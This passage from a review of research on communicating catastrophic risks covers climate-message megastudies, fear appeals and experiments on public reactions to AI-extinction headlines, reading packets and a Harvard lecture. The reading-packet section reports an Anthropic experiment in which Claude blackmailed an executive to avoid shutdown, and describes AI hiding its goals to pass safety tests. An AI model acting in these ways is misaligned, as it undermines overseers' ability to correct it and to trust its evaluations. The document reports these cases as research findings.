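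Changeist wants visitors to discover what they would choose and see how a decision changes what happens next. It is sceptical of devices that only look participatory, such as sticky notes for the next visitor, because they don't commit anyone to anything. *The Nuclear Biscuit* comes closer to this ideal than *In Other Worlds* does. But Changeist sells this kind of design and offers no visitor data showing that it works better or lasts longer.

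*Tomorrow is within us* (ESRC Centre for Sociodigital Futures, 2026) records similar worries among museum directors, artists and researchers at a symposium in Bristol in February 2026. They asked who controls visions of the future, and whether people spend too much time in other people's imaginations. Some said museums in their countries were expensive, elitist and aimed at tourists, and that presenting a vision of the future could be patronising. They also noted that immersive experiences tend to be one-off and can leave people feeling isolated or not in control.

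The symposium brought together people who make or study such work, and did not survey their visitors. Remedies they proposed included giving communities ownership of the technology, designing with more varied groups of people, and slowing down. The reason given for slowing down was that a sense of urgency can be disabling, but this is hard to reconcile with any risk that leaves little time to act. One group suggested a "Museum of the not quite sure", which would value uncertainty instead of trying to predict the future.

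Young has an answer to the charge that he imposes a vision. He told Paghdar and Ahuja that he invited many writers into his worlds because of the "fraught history of futures imposed from above", especially in modernist architecture. The Onassis Foundation's *Planet City* also presents the film as criticism, "not a neo-colonial masterplan". Working with Aboriginal collaborators brought in perspectives that science fiction often lacks, but most of the people Young invited were established writers and performers, and the public saw the result only once it was finished.

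SMASHfestUK's answer is more convincing because its young participants changed the story before the show opened, from someone else's end-of-the-world scenario to a fire in a park they knew. But only a small group can shape a show this way. Visitors still receive a story written by others, even if those others are their neighbours.

Paghdar and Ahuja also asked Young whether beautiful images might dull the urgency of the crisis. He replied that he wanted a mixture of awe and dread to draw attention to infrastructure that people rarely see. This may work for some visitors, but The Reviews Hub's critic found one series of films easy to ignore because their colours looked so much like those of AI-generated images on social media.

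The harder problem is that the effect fades, and the Barbican had the least to offer here. Young believes that imagined futures reach design studios, engineering laboratories and policy documents. That could happen even if most visitors forgot the show within a week, but it would be nearly impossible to measure. The Peabody kiosk gives people something to follow up at home. SMASHfestUK has moved on to another local disaster, and WynGriff, in *Climate Crisis*, describes a successor called *FLOOD!* that draws on the science of weather prediction and flood prevention.

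A permanent museum can also invite people back. The Museum of Tomorrow in Rio de Janeiro opened in 2015 and has had more than 8 million visitors, according to its curator, Fabio Scarano, who spoke at the Bristol symposium. Many of them had rarely or never been to a museum before. That is a strong answer to the charge of elitism, but attendance figures don't measure whether the museum changed what visitors believed or did.

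In their closing statement, the Bristol participants also recognised a duty not to create "false hope of change". This warning applies to every project that asks people to choose, because a visitor who is asked what future they want may reasonably expect someone to take notice of the answer, and a museum has no power to build that future.

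## A 63-country test of climate messages

Short messages are easier to test than exhibitions because researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to different versions. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues did this with 59,440 people in 63 countries in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). A frightening message increased people's willingness to share climate information more than any other message tested. It did not make them put more effort into a tedious task that paid for tree planting, and it may have made them stop sooner.

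### Eleven interventions and four outcomes

Vlasceanu and colleagues asked behavioural scientists around the world for ideas, received 36 and chose 11 to test. Between July 2022 and July 2023, each participant either went through one of these interventions or, in the control group, read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Everyone then faced the same four measures:

- **Belief:** how accurate they thought four statements about climate change were, from 0 to 100. One was that it poses a serious threat to humanity.
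- **Policy support:** how strongly they agreed with nine policies, such as carbon taxes and protecting forests, also from 0 to 100.
- **Sharing:** whether they would post a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions on social media. This measure left out the third of participants who did not use social media.
- **Effort:** how many pages of a dull task they completed. Each page had 60 numbers, and participants had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Every page paid for one real tree, up to a maximum of eight, and people could stop whenever they liked.

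The effort task always came last, while the order of the other three varied at random.

### What each message changed

The frightening text described climate change as faster and more destructive than scientists had expected. According to it, readers who worried only about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

A second intervention tried to reduce psychological distance, the sense that climate change affects only people far away in the distant future. Participants read about recent disasters in their own region, such as Hurricane Harvey for Americans, and wrote about how climate change would affect their family and community.

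In a third, participants thought of a child under five and imagined that child as a 30-year-old parent in about 2055. They then wrote a letter for the family to read, describing what they had done and still wanted to do to leave a habitable planet.

Three more used social norms, meaning information about what other people think or do. One was a flier inviting people to join their compatriots in cutting emissions, and another described growing concern and action around the world. The third corrected a perception gap, as the Peabody kiosk does, by showing people how many of their compatriots considered climate change a global emergency.

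| Intervention | Ranked first on | Tree planting, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening text | Sharing (+12.1 points) | Lower |
| Reduced psychological distance | Belief (+2.3 points) | Lower |
| Letter to a future generation | Policy support (+2.6 points) | Lower |
| Invitation to work together | Nothing | Lower |
| Corrected perception gap | Nothing | Lower, but higher after adjusting for time |

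The effects on belief and policy support are small, but with so many participants they are unlikely to be due to chance. Average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, so a gain of 2.3 points is about a sixth of the largest possible gain.

Correcting the perception gap had no effect on belief or policy support, which casts some doubt on the kiosk's approach. But Vlasceanu and colleagues did not measure whether people looked up a campaign group, the behavior that increased at the kiosk.

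No intervention increased tree planting. About half of all participants completed all eight pages, the maximum, which may have hidden some gains but can't explain the decreases in planting.

### Why sharing rose and effort did not

The simplest explanation is time, because the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest. Suppose someone will spend 12 minutes on a survey, the questions take five minutes and each page of numbers takes one. They have time for six pages after reading a one-minute passage from Dickens, but only three after a four-minute writing exercise, even if the exercise made them care more about the climate.

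When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent on each exercise, five interventions appeared to increase tree planting, including the message about growing concern and the correction of the perception gap. Some of the others still appeared to reduce it. These results are only suggestive, because the time people spend on an exercise depends partly on how conscientious they are, so comparing people who spent equal time loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

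A frightening text about climate collapse may also make a small effort like planting eight trees seem pointless, whereas passing on a warning is a natural reaction to alarming news and takes a few seconds. Witte's theory of fear appeals predicts something like this. But people who wrote letters about their own efforts also planted fewer trees, so a sense of futility is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

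Finally, people who had agreed to share a post might have felt that they had done their part. Vlasceanu and colleagues doubt this, because participants who were willing to share also planted more trees. But committed people probably do more of both, so the correlation doesn't show whether agreeing to share makes a given person do less afterwards. Giving half the participants the tree task first would be a better test.

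In a linked study, academics predicted how the messages would affect Americans' climate beliefs and support for policy better than the general public did, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting.

### Sceptics and believers

The effects also depended on what people already believed. Belief rose most among people who were unsure about climate change, though the exercise on psychological distance raised it even among some sceptics. Policy support rose mainly among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately, although the letter raised it at almost every level of prior belief.

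The frightening text lowered policy support among people whose belief was below about 65 out of 100, yet it made even sceptics more willing to share. Campaigners who counted only shares would have chosen this text and missed the drop in support. The invitation to work together reduced the strongest sceptics' willingness to share by up to 12 points.

The best interventions also had much stronger effects on belief and policy support in the United States and other rich Western countries than in the world as a whole. Most research on catastrophic risk uses American or British participants, so its results may look more promising than they would elsewhere.

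### The wider evidence on fear

A large review of fear appeals seems at first to contradict the tree-planting result. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people, and found that frightening messages worked, with an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of this size, a typical person who saw the frightening message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

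Fear appeals that also assured people they could do something useful had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that did not. This supports Witte's emphasis on efficacy. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even without such assurances, which is evidence against a critical point beyond which more fear does harm. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out some harm.

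The two studies' results are closer than they seem. By the conversion that Tannenbaum and colleagues used, a 12-point rise in sharing from around 50% is an effect of about 0.27, almost exactly their average. The results for effort do differ, for several reasons.

Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score for each sample. If Vlasceanu and colleagues had averaged their four outcomes the same way, the large gain in sharing could have hidden the loss in tree planting.

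The recommended actions also differ. Of the 248 samples, 202 were about health, where a step such as getting vaccinated protects the person who takes it, whereas planting a tree barely reduces the planter's own risk. Fear appeals also worked better for things people do once (0.43) than for things they must keep doing (0.21), and the tree task involved continuing page after page.

Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, with an uncertainty range from near zero to 0.45. The average was 0.14 for samples of the general public and 0.34 for university students, although this difference could be due to chance.

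Even in health, direct evidence on behaviour can be scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which measured what people did. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages affected behaviour when they stressed both how serious a danger was and how likely it was to affect the reader. Fear can therefore change behaviour, but one text about the climate may not be enough.

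### Hopeful and fearful messages since 2025

Recent experiments give little support to the idea that hope is a better way to motivate people. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 interventions or a control group. In four of the interventions, people imagined either a bad future that climate action could have prevented or a good one that it had brought about, with either themselves or someone else as the main character.

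Asking people to imagine themselves in the bad future increased their intentions to act more than any other intervention. It also made them angrier and more afraid. Imagining somebody else in the bad future had a smaller effect, and neither version of the good future clearly increased intentions. These effects were all measured against the control group, so they are weaker evidence that the bad futures worked better than the good ones than a direct comparison would be.

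Writing a letter to a future generation came a close second. It also made people more willing to share petitions and news, and strengthened their belief that climate action has an impact. People who wrote a letter felt more anger, hope and determination, which suggests that a message can evoke both hope and negative emotions. By contrast, information about carbon footprints convinced people that their actions mattered but did not make them intend to do more.

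Sinclair and colleagues measured intentions, and the studies that measured actions such as donating are less encouraging. Voelkel and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations. Similarly, *What kinds of speeches motivate climate action?* found that two speeches stressing what people share left listeners feeling less helpless and more empowered than two other speeches did, but no more likely to sign a petition or donate the maximum amount.

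The word "fear" may also cover feelings with different effects. Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 418 people in Britain for *Fear motivates and dread stalls*. Those who felt more fear supported climate policy more, while those who felt more dread supported it less. Hope did not predict policy support, and none of the ten emotions studied predicted action. These findings are correlations, so they don't show whether a frightening message would produce useful fear or paralysing dread.

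Letters seem to work less well when people only read them. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents either a factual report or an AI-written letter from the year 2050, sent by a stranger or by the parent's own child. Every version described both a good and a bad future. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had practically no effect on policy support. Donations were 3 to 4 percentage points higher than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A letter from the parent's own child did no better than one from a stranger. The letters also made the good future seem less likely.

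In that experiment, Powdthavee and colleagues kept only the 1,654 parents who had opened both futures. This left 659 people in the control group but 515 and 480 in the two letter groups, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. If the result is right, the benefit in the earlier studies may have come from writing. People who describe their own efforts to a child and say how they want to be remembered may feel committed to living up to that description.

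### Risks that nobody has seen

Climate messages can draw on events that people remember. The exercise on psychological distance used recent disasters in each participant's region, but there is no past human extinction to use in the same way. A communicator could instead use a near miss, such as the false missile alert in Hawaii, or an invented scenario, though people might dismiss the scenario as fiction. In another of the 11 interventions, participants were told that 99% of climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet. A communicator could not honestly claim a similar consensus about extinction from AI, because experts disagree.

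Participants also started out with strong beliefs about climate change. Those who were unsure changed their beliefs the most, so people with less settled views on a risk might change theirs more. But the frightening text reduced policy support among unconvinced participants, and more people may be unconvinced about an unfamiliar risk.

Tree planting also has no obvious equivalent for nuclear war or AI, so researchers would have to measure effort in another way, such as by counting donations or messages to elected representatives.

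The letter, one of the most successful interventions, would need the most changes to work for extinction risk. Participants picture a child who has grown up and started a family, but extinction would leave nobody to read the letter. None of these experiments tested whether addressing someone who will exist only if humanity avoids the danger would make prevention feel more worthwhile or just seem strange.

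## What a headline, a reading packet and a lecture about AI extinction changed

People who read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity thought it slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently care less about the harm it already does. A packet of articles on catastrophic AI risk made readers view AI's effect on society more negatively and trust safety testing less. After an hour-long lecture at Harvard by a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the audience's average estimate of the danger rose by about six percentage points. Each study asked different questions, so their results can't show whether an hour-long lecture changes people's views more than a minute of reading headlines.

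### The distraction argument

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common objection that talking about extinction draws attention away from the harms AI causes now. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts in a reply to it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has made the same complaint, as did Nick Clegg while he was an executive at Meta.

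*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI causes today. According to this argument, the distraction occurs because such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

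Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction caused the investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics and politicians with nothing to sell. The paper is not a neutral verdict, because Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development.

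These four effects concern companies and governments. But the objection also has a psychological version, which is that people have limited attention, so someone who starts to fear extinction has less left for problems like a biased hiring program or a faked video. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim.

### Five headlines

Three online experiments included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five headlines with a few lines of text below them. Some people read only about AI as a threat to humanity, some only about its present dangers, and some only about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not differ between the groups.

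Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the doomsday headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
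| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look true by chance even if all 69 were false, so Hoes and Gilardi also applied a stricter test that accounts for this. Only the two results in the top row and the +0.18 below them passed the stricter test.

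A rise of 0.25 is small, equivalent to a quarter of the readers moving up one point and the rest staying the same. On a ten-point version of the same question in June, the rise was 0.31 and did not pass the stricter test.

Only the −0.42 result looks like distraction, because people who read about doomsday in May thought immediate harms would matter less. It narrowly failed the stricter test. The June experiment found a slight change in the opposite direction, and its figures make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The June experiment is probably more reliable, because its participants rated every statement about immediate harms, while each person in May rated only one, chosen at random. A very small distraction effect is still possible.

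The February result suggests that worries about AI reinforce each other, because doomsday headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing ordinary harm. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the study, mainly argues that learning one reason to fear something rarely makes another seem less frightening. However, the control group read nothing, so any five alarming stories about AI might have had the same effect, whether or not they mentioned extinction.

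In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says people are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings support the narrower claim that participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than future catastrophes, and that they thought the immediate harms were more likely. None of the three main ratings measured worry. People can rate bias as nearly certain because it already happens and still be more afraid of extinction.

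Participants also thought existential risks would have about as much impact as immediate ones if they happened, which is odd if the outcome is the end of humanity. A scale that stops at 10 may leave no room to rate extinction much higher than mass unemployment. Or people may not have pictured what extinction would destroy, as many participants in the experiments by Schubert and colleagues apparently had not.

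Ratings are also a weak test of an argument about scarce attention, because people can rate every danger highly. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two experiments, and report that bias, misinformation and job losses stayed at the top even after people read doomsday headlines. A stronger test would be to give people ten minutes with a pile of articles, or money to divide between charities, and record their choices.

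One reader of the blog post pointed out that, conversely, talk of present harms could make extinction seem less important. One group in the experiments read only about present harms, but Hoes and Gilardi give effect sizes only for the doomsday headlines.

### What editors and legislators pay attention to

A survey lasting a few minutes can't show what newspapers print or parliaments debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see human traits in AI, accepts that the experiments are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals. It leaves open whether such talk changes which research gets funding, whose expertise governments seek and what regulators look at.

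Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who used to make the distraction argument, has said publicly that he was wrong. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes remarks in which he says he thinks the feared distraction has happened neither in individual opinion nor among the advocacy groups that influence policy. He says that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, even though they are unwilling to cooperate. The post's author thinks arguments about bias have instead hurt the safety campaigners, because some officials in Washington now associate the word "safety" with those arguments and stop listening.

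Studies of news coverage give little sign that extinction came to dominate it. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They found existential risks in about 7% of articles and societal risks in about 51%. They could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so the sample may miss much of what large newspapers published.

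*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines 74 opinion pieces about AI from leading Swedish newspapers. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. From 2022 onwards, the writers put more emphasis on short-term risks, even as warnings about extinction became prominent internationally. The paper describes the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI, which suggests that legislators were neglecting the whole subject rather than overlooking present harms because they were focused on distant ones.

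*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analyses what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work, and finds that lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53% of what they said about threats. But the study covers only discussions of work, where extinction was unlikely to come up. Britain's House of Lords agreed with critics that the apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and warned that such fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

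None of this shows what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. Societal risks might have appeared in 60% of articles instead of 51%. The share of coverage is also a poor measure of influence, since one meeting between a prime minister and a few chief executives may matter more than a thousand articles. The news data end in October 2024, before the surge of coverage in September 2026, when editors had a much stronger reason to put extinction on the front page.

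### A packet of articles

Headlines give people a conclusion with hardly any reasons. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave some participants reasons as well. Their main question was whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, but they also needed to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, so they put together what they called the Doomsday packet.

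The reading packet contained excerpts from three articles. One, from the Center for AI Safety, compared the power of AI with that of nuclear weapons and explained how a machine might hide its goals to pass safety tests. Another, from the *New York Times*, was about Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In the third, Anthropic described an experiment in which its model Claude, placed in a fictional company, blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down.

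Hou and colleagues recruited Americans with no background in computer science between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI, read their packet, took a short test on each article and then answered questions about AI again. Of the 100 people given the Doomsday packet, 97 answered at least seven of the nine test questions correctly and stayed in the analysis. Their scores make it likely that they had read the articles.

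Hou and colleagues judged the results using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the observed answers are if the packet changed people's views than if it had no effect. They treated values between one third and three as inconclusive and values above ten as strong evidence of a change.

The Bayes factor for a change in opinion was about 147,000 for AI's overall effect on society and about 37 for trust in safety testing. For fear of losing control of AI it was 0.68, which is inconclusive. Someone who initially thought a change was as likely as no change should be 97% sure after seeing the answers that trust in safety testing had changed, but only 41% sure that fear of losing control had.

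The average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale, which is noticeable but far short of a reversal of opinion. An enormous Bayes factor means that a change almost certainly happened, but it doesn't measure how large the change was.

The inconclusive result is surprising, because losing control of AI was one of the packet's main subjects. It may be due to Hou and colleagues asking different questions on this topic before and after the reading, to avoid repetition. Beforehand, people said whether they agreed that AI can influence opinions, which is easy to accept. Afterwards, they said whether they agreed with a much stronger claim, that humans might become unable to turn advanced AI off. Without the reading, agreement would probably have fallen.

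Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, so this can be checked against the other 718 participants, who read neutral explanations of AI and answered the same questions.

| Average answer | Doomsday readers, before and after | Change | Change in the four neutral groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | 2.25 to 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 to 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
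| Humans could lose control of AI | 3.21 to 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

Agreement that humans could lose control fell in every group, but it fell least among people who had read the Doomsday packet. The packet may therefore have made readers more afraid of losing control, and the harder questions may have hidden the effect. Hou and colleagues did not test this comparison, and the gap is fairly small between the Doomsday readers and the two most similar groups, who read about chatbots and other language models and whose agreement fell by 0.29 and 0.41.

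The same comparison strengthens the other two findings. Trust rose in all four neutral groups, so the fall in trust is unlikely to be the result of harder questions, although the questions about safety testing did change between the two surveys. The question about AI's effect on society was identical both times.

The evidence favoured no change in how much readers blamed users or developers when AI causes harm, or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers. This is some evidence that demand effects do not fully explain the other changes, because participants trying to please the researchers might have given more negative answers on these questions too. Hou and colleagues did not ask readers how likely extinction was or follow up with them later.

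### Human-like wording

Critics of AI companies often argue that phrases such as "the model thinks" or "the system decides" lead people to overestimate what AI can do and feed both hype and fear. If they are right, describing a machine that "wants" to survive may frighten people partly because of the verb.

Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of each neutral packet, one of which described AI in less human-like terms. For that version, they replaced verbs that people associate with human abilities, or rewrote sentences so that AI was a tool somebody used rather than something acting by itself. For example, the statement that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do" became a statement that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them". Half of the packets were about language models and half were about the recommendation systems that companies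 such as Netflix and Amazon use.

When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of their 13 measures, including fear of losing control, trust in testing and AI's effect on society. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining measure, whether AI will become as good as human teachers.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether people who read human-like descriptions start to write that way themselves. Participants described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and again the wording of the packets made no clear difference. Readers of the Doomsday packet used more human-like phrases afterwards, with a Bayes factor of 2.7. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence of an effect, though it is inconclusive by their own standard.

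This is reassuring for writers who can't always avoid saying that a model "learns". But Hou and colleagues changed the verbs only in the neutral packets, so the result may not hold for frightening texts. Testing a version of the Doomsday packet in plainer language would show whether readers fear the facts or the portrayal of AI as a character. The edits were also much milder than the Misalignment Museum's portrayal of a machine that apologised to its victims. Small effects might build up in people who read such phrases every day for years.

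### An hour at Harvard

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. "It" is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The title does at least two of the four things that Entman thought a frame could do, since it defines the problem and names its cause. It also suggests a remedy, which *The Day After* lacked, by implying that nobody should build superintelligence.

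Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, spoke about the book at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a talk of about 13 minutes, a conversation of about 35 minutes and another 13 minutes of audience questions. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, led the conversation and raised objections he had collected from colleagues. For example, he asked whether language models might be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and may understand human values better.

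The audience answered an anonymous survey on their phones before and after. For the main question, they chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is close to the usual definition of an existential risk. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys.

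The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same range. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but a median calculated this way can only move between the midpoints of ranges, so someone who moved from 58% to 62% would count as having moved from 50% to 70%.

The size of the shift depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

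| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the ten self-described experts moved up and only two moved down, so we can't tell whether experts found the objections persuasive or had already heard all the arguments. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event. People whose opinions had just changed may have concluded that they had known only "a little", while people who were unmoved may have felt they already knew the subject well. This could produce part of the pattern in the table even if both groups knew the same amount beforehand.

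#### How much of the rise came from the talk?

The lecture audience was not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier surveys. Their results may not generalize to people who would never attend an event with that title. But self-selection doesn't explain why their estimates rose, because Kestin and Soares compared each person's estimates before and after the lecture.

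Losing half the audience casts more doubt on the size of the rise. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have left early because they were unconvinced. If none of the forty changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The survey also had no comparison group. Very little other news could have reached people during a one-hour event, but repeated questions and demand effects may have raised the answers, even though the survey was anonymous. Surveying a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half afterwards would have avoided the repeated questions.

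The survey told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The wording was the same both times, so it is unlikely to have caused the rise, but it does affect what the percentages mean. Someone who sees a 70% risk if nobody intervenes, a 10% risk if governments do, and an even chance that governments will would answer 70%, although their overall estimate is 40%. The audience's figure of 57% is therefore an estimate of the risk if companies are left largely unimpeded, not of humanity's overall chance of disaster.

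The wording also makes the answers hard to compare with those of experts. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question without that assumption. Their median answer was 5% and their average was 16%. Kestin and Soares list the wording, the self-selected audience and more than two years of progress in AI among the reasons for the difference.

Soares co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study of its effect, while Kestin moderated the event he was evaluating. As with the makers of *On the Morning You Wake*, this is a reason to read their interpretation more carefully than their numbers. For example, they summarise their main result with a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares whichever alternative best fits the data with the possibility that upward and downward moves were equally likely. Choosing the alternative that way makes the evidence for it look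 stronger. A Bayes factor that treated every possible split as equally plausible beforehand would be about 590. The evidence for an upward shift is still very strong, and they openly report the experts' lack of movement and most of the weaknesses above.

### Is a higher estimate a better one?

Campaigners often treat a rise in people's estimates as a success, as Alexia Georgiadis did explicitly in a study described in *Paper Summary* (2023). Working for the Existential Risk Observatory, she gave 500 Americans and Dutch people a news article or video about AI risk. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, but the study had no comparison group. She counted any increase as an effect in raising awareness, and no change or a decrease as no effect. This measure would count a move from 90% to 95% as a success but not a move from 60% to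 20%, even if the person had thought hard about the article.

One reader of the summary, who was planning a similar project, did not want to measure success by how many people "have a new nightmare to stress them out". Another replied that people can handle the emotion and have a right to know. Both could be right, but people know more only if their new beliefs are better supported than their old ones.

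It is hard to judge whether people's estimates of AI risk became more accurate, because nobody knows the correct probability. The Harvard audience's estimates started far above the median AI researcher's and rose further. We can't assume that the rise was an improvement, but the wider gap doesn't prove that the audience became less accurate either, since the researchers answered a different question in 2023 and may have been too optimistic.

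Kestin and Soares see signs that people were genuinely updating their beliefs. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. But a persuasive speaker may also make people feel more certain without improving their understanding. People with little prior knowledge gained the most confidence, 0.8 points, after about an hour in which the main speaker held one view.

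The difference between newcomers and experts is equally ambiguous. If Soares's arguments are sound, newcomers should raise their estimates when they first hear them, and people who already know them should not. If the arguments are weak but persuasive, newcomers should also raise their estimates, and experts who know the replies should keep theirs the same or lower them. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities because it had no questions about which arguments had persuaded people or what they thought was the best reply.

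In the headline experiments, five headlines raised people's ratings of what AI could do even though they contained almost no argument, so ratings can rise with very little new understanding. The Doomsday packet, by contrast, gave readers a specific reason to trust safety testing less, which was that an AI might behave well only while somebody was testing it. Their loss of trust could still have been excessive, since the packet included no case for testing.

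A better study of a talk like the one at Harvard would ask people to explain how an AI could escape human control and to give the strongest objection to that account. It could also randomly assign half of those who signed up to a speaker who thinks the danger is small. If the two audiences then gave very different estimates, the choice of speaker would have mattered more than the evidence. If their estimates were close and they could explain both sides, it would be much easier to conclude that they had learned something.

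People might estimate the risk accurately and still not want to do anything about it. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Kestin and Soares recorded what people did afterwards. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that existential risk performed worst of the message themes they compared.

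## A test of which AI risks move people to act

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. The team concluded that campaigners who fear extinction should start with more familiar harms. That conclusion is in some doubt because in September 2026 a researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone drew more than 100 million views within days.

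### Fifteen screens of four messages

The test covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each theme had three messages of similar length. Each screen showed four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and participants chose the most and least compelling. Pollsters call this method best-worst scaling, or maximum difference scaling.

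Each person saw 15 screens of four messages, or 60 showings in total, so they saw each message about 3.3 times. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the whole sample.

This method has an advantage over asking people to rate messages one at a time, because many people rate nearly everything highly. Choosing from four messages forces them to show a preference and is much easier than ranking all 18.

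The simplest way to score the answers is to subtract the number of times people chose a message as worst from the number of times they chose it as best. In this invented example, 100 people each see one screen with the same four messages:

| Message about | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −15 |
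| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

In the real test, messages about jobs came first, those about children also did very well, and those about weapons of mass destruction had modest support. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as worst more often than as best, and extinction had the lowest average.

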